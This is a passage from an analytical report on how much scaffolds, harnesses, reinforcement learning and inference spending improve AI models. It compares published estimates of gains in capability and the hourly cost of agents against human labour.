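Toolformer did not significantly improve at translation, even though it had access to a translation system. A method that lets a model look up similar passages while predicting text had a gain of 43 on one collection of text, 8 to 17 on another, and almost none on two more. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900 when human raters compared its answers. However, it had been trained to do well on exactly those ratings, and it barely improved on many standard language tests.

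The survey generally used the highest gain it found on each benchmark. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the original researchers may also have chosen benchmarks that favoured their methods. The range of 5 to 30 therefore describes how much a technique helps where it works well. Extra pre-training tends to improve a model on a much wider range of tasks, so a technique that matches the effect of a training run ten times as large on arithmetic is worth less overall than the larger run itself.

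### Whether the gains accumulate

The five gains in the table can't be multiplied together to get their combined effect. Their product would be equivalent to about 3 million times the compute, some 600 times the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Davidson's team suspected that each further technique adds less when applied to the same task, but they had too few cases where techniques were measured both separately and together to check.

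AlphaCode's developers added six techniques one after another to a 1-billion-parameter model. The share of problems it solved started at 6.7% and, after each addition, was 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2%. Three of the additions lowered the score slightly. Together, the six techniques had a gain of about 6, no more than many single techniques in the survey.

A more recent system shows why the gains overlap. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a program that solves visual puzzles by inferring a rule from a few example grids. It asks models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to 29 candidate answers, some produced from a text version of the puzzle, some from a picture, and some by writing code. Three judges, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then read the full reasoning behind every candidate and choose two answers to submit.

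The system scored 72.9% on the hidden test set at $38.99 a puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9% at $1.90 a puzzle. The software added 20 points at about 20 times the price. Failed calls to OpenAI's servers probably inflated that price, since Land's own run on the public puzzles scored 76.1% at $19.69 a puzzle.

In the public run, 130 test grids were hard enough to need all 29 candidates. Land's counts imply that the code candidates included a correct answer for 95 of them. Adding the text candidates raised this to 102, and the picture candidates raised it to 108. Each approach found some answers that the others missed, but most of the answers it found were also found by another approach.

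The system also sometimes failed to choose the correct candidate. In the public run, at least one candidate was correct for 144 of the 167 test grids, but the system got only 128 right. Using judges to choose gave seven more correct answers than a majority vote would have, and accounted for about 13% of the total cost.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports a similar partial overlap in the errors corrected by scaffolds that several AI models wrote for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini. Because each scaffold corrected some errors that others missed, combining them could plausibly help more than using the best one alone, but less than the sum of their separate gains.

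### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

Developers now often call the software around a model its harness. It controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it retains from earlier steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, compares one model under two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long.

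| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the cost fell by more than a quarter. The adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the runs where both harnesses solved the game. A model that retains its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work out the game again at every move.

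Unusually, better performance came with a lower running cost here, but the 37-point gain partly reflects the removal of a handicap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar comparison with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after each action and eventually dropped its oldest messages. In OpenAI's test on the public games, keeping the reasoning and condensing the message history raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI trains its models to work with both settings and already uses them in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming product, so customers of those products would not see the same gain.

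It's easy to credit the model with an improvement that came from the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% used the adapter for Astra and the Standard harness for Sol. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, which is more than the change of harness added.

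### Large and small effects elsewhere

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that, for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another under one standard harness. Changing the harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%. On a smaller test of the same kind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% under one harness and 34% under another.

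Zhang's team also said that an experiment varying both model and harness would refute their claim if it found that the model mattered more. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) comes close to being that experiment. It ran three open-weight models under three harnesses on 642 tasks. The choice of model accounted for 2.7% of the variation in success or failure, and the harness for 0.3%. Both shares are small because most of the variation came from the tasks and from chance, but if about half the attempts succeeded, they would correspond to typical differences in success rate of roughly 8 percentage points between models and 3 between harnesses.

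The harness had a larger effect on cost. Kimi K3, one of the models, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one harness and 2.6 million under another. *BankerToolBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in investment banking, where changing the harness affected quality modestly and running time substantially.

The choice of harnesses probably explains much of the disagreement. Three competent general-purpose harnesses will give similar results, but a badly suited or specialised one can make a large difference. *SpatialBench* (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on analysing biological data. The model scored 38.4% with a basic harness, 48.1% with Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool) and 61.7% with a third harness, Latch. The improvement came mainly on tasks with many steps.

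Adding more software doesn't reliably help. Zhang's team cites a case in which reducing an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a winning entry that had its best run with all its extra components switched off.

### Techniques that become part of the model

Chain of thought began as a prompt, but developers now train models to reason at length without being asked. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the gain from this change, using an S-shaped curve instead of the straight line. Its central estimate is about 10 on mathematics and science tests, with a range from 1 to 100. In the Claude models it examined, training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Training may also replace some scaffolding. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a 2025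 article by Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain, who expect developers to train agents to work together instead of coordinating them through elaborate prompts.

If models absorb these techniques, outside software should add less to newer ones. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, partly supports this. On software repair, GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The test's ceiling would explain some of the smaller spread, but the spread still shrinks by about two-thirds on the logistic scale used for Epoch's index. Land also expects his system's lead over single models to narrow, and reports that newer models had begun to close the gap at a fraction of the cost.

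More capable models sometimes gain more from scaffolding than weaker ones do. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes a study by Starace on GAIA, a set of practical research tasks, in which changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 28 points. Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold, but at the harder level the most capable model gained the most. Another study, of ten models, found that more capable models benefited less when repairing a specific fault but more on open-ended programming. Better models may need less help with familiar work but make better use of it on harder work.

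The gain previously measured for a technique no longer applies to a model that has already learned to use it. For example, a forecast that starts from a reasoning model and then multiplies its compute by 9 to account for chain-of-thought prompting would count the same improvement twice.

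## Improving reasoning by reinforcement learning

Developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to train models to reason at length. OpenAI's first model of this kind was o1, followed by o3 and GPT-5. On the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the first attempt, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved about 10%.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, included a two-panel chart showing the model's AIME accuracy rising with the compute used for RL and with the compute used to answer each question. OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes. Much of the public argument about the cost of RL still relies on this chart because leading developers have published little else.

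### What an attempt costs and what it teaches

In reinforcement learning, the model has to write the text it trains on, whereas pre-training uses text that already exists. Given a mathematics problem, the model may write ten thousand tokens of reasoning before it answers, and a program then checks the answer.

Writing an attempt takes about 2N operations per token, where *N* is the number of parameters, and learning from it takes 6N, as in pre-training. RL therefore needs about a third more arithmetic per token than pre-training. The difference in processor time is larger because a model writes its tokens one after another, which leaves much of a processor idle, whereas training can process a finished text all at once. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that RL uses 5% to 20% of a processor's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training.

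RL's bigger handicap is that the model can learn very little from each score. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), another essay by Toby Ord, estimates this in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For most of pre-training, each new token gives the model about 3 bits of information it could not have predicted. A right-or-wrong score gives it at most 1 bit, however long the attempt was. For an attempt of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, a thirty-thousandth of the pre-training figure. Ord guesses that attempts at long software tasks take a million tokens, which makes the ratio a hundred times smaller.

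Even that single bit is a best case. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the score provides on average

−p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 when it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0.08 at 99%. As the model improves, the developer needs harder problems, and those tend to require longer attempts.

These figures are upper limits on how much a model can learn, so they can't be converted directly into costs. The actual cost of improvement has to be estimated from measured scores. Ord points out that a model may absorb only part of the information it receives, that a grader can give partial credit, and that much of the text on the internet is hardly worth learning. By contrast, it is nearly always worth knowing whether an answer was right.

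### Reading the o1 chart

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, November 2025) compares the slopes of the two panels, each of which covers a 100-fold range of compute. Over that range, more inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same gain should take twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times the RL compute.

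He checked this against a chart from the launch of o3, which shows scores on another version of the AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. o1 accounted for the first thousandfold increase and o3 for the last tenfold.

Ord's 10,000 is a round number. The table gives more exact figures calculated from the readings, one using a straight line through the scores and the other using the S-shaped logistic curve from Epoch's index.

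| Curve | Measured rise | Increase needed for 20% to 80%, straight line | Same, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference compute | 20% to 80% over 100-fold | 100-fold | 100-fold |
| o1, RL compute | 33% to 66% over 100-fold | 4,300-fold | 11,000-fold |
| o1 and o3, RL compute | 26% to 88% over 10,000-fold | 7,400-fold | 4,500-fold |

The charts are consistent with any figure from about 4,000 to 11,000. In each case, RL compute has to grow by nearly the square of the factor that inference compute would need for the same improvement, so a tenfold increase in RL compute helps about as much as letting the model think three times as long.

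A comparison of finished models fits this rule. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on tests of programming and science. Ord says another tenfold increase in RL would produce this reduction. But the GPT-5 comparison is weak evidence for the rule, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's RL compute and a better base model could also explain the reduction.

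### From a test score to a GPT-sized step

To compare RL with pre-training, Ord estimated that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times more RL compute. He converted pre-training compute into inference compute, then inference compute into RL compute, based on estimates at each step.

| Link | Ord's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute for one GPT generation | 100-fold | Rounded; the estimates in Forethought's essay give about 70-fold |
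| Inference compute with the same effect | 1,000-fold | Estimates from two studies, one of them on board games |
| RL compute with the same effect | 1,000,000-fold | The square of 1,000, from the o1 and o3 charts |

All three are proxies. Ord calls the result an educated guess, though he also calls the scaling "breathtakingly inefficient".

If a pre-training increase of *P* matches an inference increase of P^1.5, and RL needs the square of that, then the RL increase is P³. Cubing a number magnifies any error in it. Starting from 70 instead of 100 gives about 340,000 instead of 1 million. The straight line through the o1 panels implies that RL needs 1.8 times as many tenfold increases as inference, rather than twice as many, which gives about 280,000 for a 100-fold step. Both changes together give about 110,000, so rounding alone can change the result by a factor of nine. The calculation also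 assumes that the slopes hold well beyond the ranges in the charts.

Even the lowest of these figures is enormous, but all of them depend on the assumption that OpenAI's slope from 2024 and 2025 applies to RL in general.

### An open experiment

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) has the best public data on how RL scales. Researchers at Meta and several universities used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to compare training methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning to solve mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems and regularly measured the model's pass rate on them, with 16 attempts at each.

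The team first tested individual training choices in runs of about 4,000 processor-hours. They combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 processor-hours to see whether each still helped. Finally, they trained one model for 100,000 processor-hours. In a typical run, 64 of the 80 processors only wrote attempts while the other 16 trained the model, even though writing takes about a quarter of the arithmetic.

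They described each run with an S-shaped formula:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here *R* is the pass rate after compute *C*, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. *A* is the ceiling that the pass rate would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. *B* sets how steeply the curve rises through the middle.

For the longest run, the fit gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 hours. After 50,000 hours, (10,909/50,000)^1.70 is 0.075, so the model should have achieved 1/1.075, or 93%, of its possible gain.

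| Processor hours | Share of possible gain | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6,250 | 28% | – |
| 12,500 | 56% | 28 points |
| 25,000 | 80% | 25 points |
| 50,000 | 93% | 13 points |
| 100,000 | 98% | 5 points |
| 200,000 | 99% | 2 points |

In the middle of the curve, each doubling of compute adds a similar amount to the pass rate, so the compute needed grows exponentially with the pass rate. Higher up, the same gain takes far more compute, and no amount of compute raises the pass rate above 64.5% with this recipe. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of training, and the results from the next 50,000 hours followed it closely.

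As an RL run nears its recipe's ceiling, the remaining gap shrinks as a power law in compute. With B = 1.70, halving the gap takes only 1.5 times the compute, whereas halving the reducible loss in pre-training takes about 50 times. Closing the gap entirely would still leave a third of the problems unsolved, and solving those would take something other than a longer run.

### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

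Some changes to the recipe raised *A*, and others mainly helped the model approach the same *A* with less compute. Three identical runs showed that differences in *A* of less than about 0.02 could be chance.

| Version of ScaleRL | A | B | C_mid (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8 billion parameters, batches of 768 | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Batches of 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Longer attempts, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
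| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

A batch is the set of attempts used for each adjustment of the weights. Larger batches and longer attempts raised the highest pass rate that training could reach but slowed early progress. According to the fitted curves, if both batch sizes start from a pass rate of 30%, the model with small batches would be at 59% after 10,000 hours and the one with large batches at 46%. The large-batch model would overtake the other only at about 40,000 hours. A developer who could run only the 10,000-hour trial would therefore choose the worse method for a long run.

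Other choices mostly affected speed. These included how the procedure averaged its adjustments over attempts of different lengths, and how it rescaled the scores within a batch. Whether a choice limits the final result evidently depends on what else is in the recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version, but removing it from the finished recipe made little difference.

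The larger model had the highest performance ceiling, and it needed only a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute to outperform it. That figure excludes the compute used to pre-train the larger model. Similarly, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, which describes a programming model from the company Cursor, Rush reports that lower pre-training loss led to better performance after RL. Pre-training and RL are therefore only partial substitutes, and spending on one can change the returns to the other.

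### How much better methods could change

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the o1 chart behind Ord's estimate has few points and no numbers on its compute axes, and that outsiders don't know details that could affect the slope. The small number of points remains a problem, but Ord's paper includes a second copy of the chart, also from OpenAI, which has relative numbers on the axes and confirms the 100-fold range.

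Epoch's stronger argument is that better methods can steepen the slope. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve rose more than twice as steeply as that of GRPO, a widely used method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL when training o1 and o3, because RL was a small part of the total cost. Epoch thinks methods have probably improved considerably since then, largely through better and more varied practice tasks.

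A steeper slope would greatly reduce these increases, because the slope determines the exponent. If RL's slope doubled, the 10,000-fold increase would fall to 100-fold, the same as for inference, and the millionfold increase for a GPT-sized step would fall to a thousandfold.

However, the comparison with GRPO probably does not carry over to OpenAI. Epoch acknowledges that the ScaleRL runs were far smaller than the training of o1 and o3. The GRPO run was also a weak baseline because it became unstable after about 6,000 hours, and OpenAI's private method in 2024 may already have been better. On the o3 chart, the last tenfold increase roughly followed the earlier line, with no sign of a doubled slope, even though OpenAI had had time to improve its methods. This evidence covers only one more tenfold increase.

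Epoch is right that nobody should rely on the figure of 10,000. Its objection is much weaker against the claim that cost grows exponentially with the score, since a steeper line on the same kind of chart still represents exponential growth. Epoch also agrees with Ord that adding inference compute often seems more efficient than adding RL for tasks a model can already solve with more thinking.

### One set of points, two curves

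Ord extrapolated with a straight line, although he expected the line to be the middle of a longer S-curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-curve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested both the line and the S-curve on the same training runs in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026).

They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some programming. They fitted both formulas, the straight line and the S-curve, to the first 200 training steps, then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps, both formulas accounted for more than 99% of the variation on average and were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run levelled off, as the S-curve predicted, and the straight line increasingly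 overestimated its scores.

In ScaleRL's longest run, the S-curve rises from 21% of the model's possible gain at 5,000 hours to 80% at 25,000 hours. A straight line drawn between those two points on a logarithmic compute axis stays within 2 percentage points of the curve, which is well within the noise of most RL experiments. Extended to 100,000 hours, the line predicts 132% of the possible gain, while the curve predicts 98%.

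A developer with data only from the middle of a run therefore can't tell whether the next tenfold increase in compute will add as much as the last one or almost nothing. A good fit to that data doesn't settle the question, and a run long enough to settle it may cost more than the answer is worth. Assuming a ceiling is safer for a score that can't exceed 100%, but the developer still has to estimate its level. Khatri and colleagues got unreliable estimates when they fitted a power law to their longest run. The fit put the ceiling at 100% when it used the data between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, and at 74% when they left out the first few thousand hours. The S-curve gave 64.5% both times.

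ScaleRL's forecasts were also easier than those a developer usually has to make, because the held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues found that predictions were less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics.

### Deep gains and broad gains

Each step in pre-training from one GPT generation to the next improved the models at nearly everything people write about. Ord suspects that RL makes a model much better at the tasks it practises but helps less with others, because each attempt gives the model so little information. If so, RL that matched a GPT generation's gain on a mathematics test would still fall short of that generation's overall gain, and his millionfold estimate would understate how much RL must be scaled up to equal it.

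Cheng's team found that training on mathematics consistently improved performance in mathematics. On many other subjects, when the Qwen model and a Gemma model from Google were trained on identical problems, one improved and the other got worse. Gains from RL can therefore transfer to other subjects, but a developer can't rely on this.

The team also measured the share of problems a model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. RL often lowered this share, especially in mathematics, even as it raised the success rate on a single attempt. In those cases, the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally but lost some rarer successes. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the Qwen model had rarely succeeded before, RL raised the single-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. The gains from using compute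 for RL seem to depend on what the model could do beforehand.

### When RL stops being nearly free

RL produced the most visible progress of 2024 and 2025, despite its inefficiency, because developers started with very little of it. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, multiplying it by ten raises their combined compute by only about 9%.

The table shows four tenfold increases, using a $200 million pre-training run as a round-number example. Based on Ord's reading of the o1 and o3 charts, each tenfold increase would add about 15 percentage points to an AIME score in the middle of the range.

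| RL compute, relative to pre-training | Total training compute, relative to pre-training | Increase in the total | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times | $18 million |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times | $180 million |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times | $1.8 billion |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 times | $18 billion |

RL's cost grows exponentially throughout the table, but the total rises slowly at first because the fixed cost of pre-training makes up most of it. This part of Ord's argument doesn't depend on the disputed slope. Better methods could improve the results in each row, but once RL costs as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL would still multiply the total cost by 5.5.

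Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training cost. By his rule, that increase would have improved models by the equivalent of one GPT generation. A second millionfold increase would multiply total training cost by about a million. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 processors, so a second increase for that model would take the equivalent of a million data centres of that size.

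How close developers are to this point is only partly known. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 100,000 processor-hours for RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used roughly as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the October version of his paper, Ord (2025) expected one more cheap tenfold increase. A month later he allowed for either a tenfold or a 100-fold increase, which gives some idea of how uncertain the starting point was.

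The clearest later case is from Cursor, a smaller developer. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor used 20 times as much RL as for the previous version, on the same pre-trained model, and spent more compute on post-training than on pre-training. If nearly all the post-training compute was RL, the previous version's RL used at least about 5% as much compute as pre-training. Assuming it was close to 5%, the 20-fold increase roughly doubled the total training compute, and another 20-fold increase would multiply the total by more than ten.

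Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing in an industry newsletter, report that the largest developers are focusing intensely on scaling up RL compute, but there seem to be no published figures for its share of training in the leading models of 2026. The share also depends on who paid for pre-training. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from another company, and trained it further on text and code before starting RL. Cursor didn't pay for the original pre-training, so RL probably makes up a much larger part of its training costs, and a tenfold increase in RL compute would be expensive from the start.

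## Paying for capability at each use

Reinforcement learning improves a model partly by helping it make good use of longer reasoning, so some of the cost comes after training, each time someone uses the model. This cost is highest for agents, which work through a task in many steps, reading files, running programs and correcting their mistakes. One task can take millions of tokens, and the user pays for them even if the agent fails.

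### What agents cost by the hour

In his December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether agents are becoming more expensive relative to human workers. He defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon divided by the length of that horizon, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. If a two-hour task at the agent's horizon costs $20, the agent costs $10 an hour, however quickly it finishes. If horizons and costs both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, agents become less competitive with people even as they manage longer tasks.

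Ord got this figure from a METR chart that plots each agent's time horizon against spending per task on logarithmic axes. METR's total spending on its tests doesn't give the figure, because METR runs each agent until the results stop improving, and sometimes far beyond that point.

If the hourly cost is a constant *r*, spending *C* buys a horizon of h = C/r, which is a straight line of slope 1 on this chart. The curve for human workers follows such a line closely, because METR measures tasks in human working time and an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' curves bend, so Ord found the cheapest constant-cost line that touches each one. The horizon grows faster than spending up to the point where they touch, and more slowly after it. He then marked a saturation point where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the point of contact, so that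 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He acknowledges that this threshold is arbitrary.

| Worker | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled person | about $120 | about $120 |
| o3 | $40 at its cheapest | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its cheapest | $13 at the start of its final plateau |
| GPT-5 | $13 on tasks of about 45 minutes | $120 on tasks of 2 hours |

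By these figures, GPT-5's cost per task rises from about $10 at 45 minutes to $240 at two hours. The cost increases 25 times while the task length increases 2.7 times, so over this range cost grows roughly as task length to the power of 3.3. An attempt by o3 at a 1.5-hour task costs $525, and half of such attempts fail. A METR (2026) note on measuring agents includes the cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. For o3 this is $1,050 even if checking the result costs nothing, compared with $180 for a person.

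Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest points and at saturation. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He expected practical use of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend.

His own caveats weaken the case considerably. The chart covers only a few models, and he did not calculate a trend line. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from o1's prices, and he suspected that the true costs were several times lower. A second chart, in tokens instead of dollars, supports this suspicion because it shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others. Some agents also did not submit their answers until the budget had almost run out, which distorted the ends of their curves.

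Another problem with the method is that it probably makes Ord's figures too high, by an amount that varies between models. The dollar figure on the chart is a limit on spending per task, and an attempt still running at the limit counts as a failure. An agent with a two-hour horizon also solves some eight-hour tasks, and those successes help raise its horizon to two hours. Suppose it spends $10 for every hour of human work it replaces. It needs a limit of $80 to finish the eight-hour tasks, and dividing $80 by its two-hour horizon gives $40 an hour, four times the real rate.

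### Longer tasks take more work

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that returns diminish only if an agent's cost rises relative to what a person would charge for the same task. A rising cost per task doesn't show this by itself, because tasks that involve more work also cost more when people do them. A programmer, for example, costs eight times as much for a day as for an hour. Epoch AI credits Greenblatt with this point in its reply to Ord.

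A made-up example shows the difference.

| Model | Task length | Cost of the task | Share of human cost at $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 hour | $6 | 5% |
| Newer model, constant share | 8 hours | $48 | 5% |
| Newer model, rising share | 8 hours | $480 | 50% |

Both newer models cost more per task than the older one. Developers could repeat the first kind of advance many times and agents would still be competitive, but one more advance of the second kind would make an agent five times as expensive as a person.

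Greenblatt's curves show cost rising in proportion to task length at first, then much faster as the agent nears the limit of its ability. With better models, cost stays proportional up to longer task lengths. He drew the curves from invented data to explain the idea, so they are not evidence that real agents behave this way.

Ord's hourly cost is also a comparison with human labour, so the two largely agree on what to measure. They disagree about whether this cost is rising from one leading model to the next.

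### Tokens and task length

Some of the most direct evidence comes from *More compute, more capability*, an article by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking exercises, and found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. That number grew in proportion to the time a skilled person needs for the task, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore took roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens, which fits Greenblatt's view.

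However, AISI's rounded examples don't match its fitted power. AISI says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. If token use grows a thousandfold when a task is 60 times longer, the power is about 1.7, and the step from an hour to a 40-hour week implies about 1.9. The fitted power deserves more weight than the examples, but AISI hadn't yet published the full analysis. The data also exclude tasks that no agent solved, which may well be the most expensive.

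*Think Fast* (2026), a study of what models can answer without writing out their reasoning, finds a slightly steeper relation. It measures each model's limit both by how long the questions take humans and by how many reasoning tokens o3-mini, a small reasoning model, needs to answer them. A limit ten times as long in human time was about 15 times as high in tokens. Tokens per human hour would then rise by about half with each tenfold increase in task length.

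Extending a single model's horizon by giving it a larger token budget costs more. AISI raised the limit on its hacking exercises from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. One recent model's 80% horizon grew from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14. A 20-fold increase in the budget therefore made the horizon six or seven times as long.

| Measurement | Power of task length by which cost rises |
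|---|---|
| Human labour | 1 |
| Cheapest success on each task, AISI | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Reasoning tokens, *Think Fast* | 1.2 |
| Larger budgets for a given model, AISI | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| GPT-5 from 45 minutes to 2 hours, Ord | 3.3 |

The first three rows compare shorter tasks with longer ones, while the last two show what it costs to get better results from one model. Much of the dispute comes from conflating the two. A model's costs can rise steeply near its limit while the next model does the same tasks cheaply.

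AISI found that horizons doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 with the limit held at 2.5 million tokens. They would hardly have grown at a fixed budget if bigger budgets were the main source of progress. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens, so roughly three-fifths of that faster growth was available without raising the limit. This is good evidence for Greenblatt's side, although it comes from hacking exercises, and newer models may cost more per token.

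*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from the same institute, found that newer models usually did better with large budgets because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. METR's note quotes the paper's finding that better efficiency contributed less. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model plateaued within the usual budget. Extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

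How cost grows again depends on how capability is measured. In earlier hacking tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Cost therefore grows exponentially with the success rate, even though it grows as a power law in the horizon.

### When more spending stops helping

An attempt often costs more because the agent is stuck. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models each attempt 500 software repairs four times. When they compared a model's attempts at the same repair, the success rate rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the more expensive attempts, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files.

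Task length is also a poor guide to the cost of a single repair. About 7% of the repairs that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair expected to take over an hour. Where cost is proportional to task length, this is true only on average over many tasks, so a user with one task could pay far more or less.

Open-ended problems allow a more direct comparison between AI agents and people, because both can keep improving a result. In a second study, METR (2026) used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contestants that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. It then gave agents the same problem and looked for the budget at which spending the same money on a person would have achieved as much.

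METR spent more than $10,000 and put that budget at between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. With $3,000, a person would have made training only about 1.2% faster. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no real improvement, but the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did. Running experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most cases, so counting only tokens would have left out most of the cost. The estimate for a person is very uncertain, but the agents' gains slowed so sharply that METR doubts cheaper experiments would change the result much.

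*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other open-ended problems. Agents improved quickly at first, then so slowly that making several fresh attempts worked better than continuing one. Human contestants in past competitions kept improving, and their gains grew faster than their effort.

Greenblatt's argument is stronger for tasks with a definite end, where agents have completed longer work without a matching rise in tokens. Ord's concern applies better to open-ended work, where an agent's last improvements can cost more than a person's. His price data were not good enough to establish his broader claim that hourly costs are rising exponentially across leading models.

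### A quadratic cost

One part of an agent's cost can grow quadratically. A language model has no memory between calls, so the software around it sends the whole history of the task at every step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's account of its programming agent, describes how the prompt grows with the conversation. InfoQ (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the amount of data sent over a conversation "quadratic".

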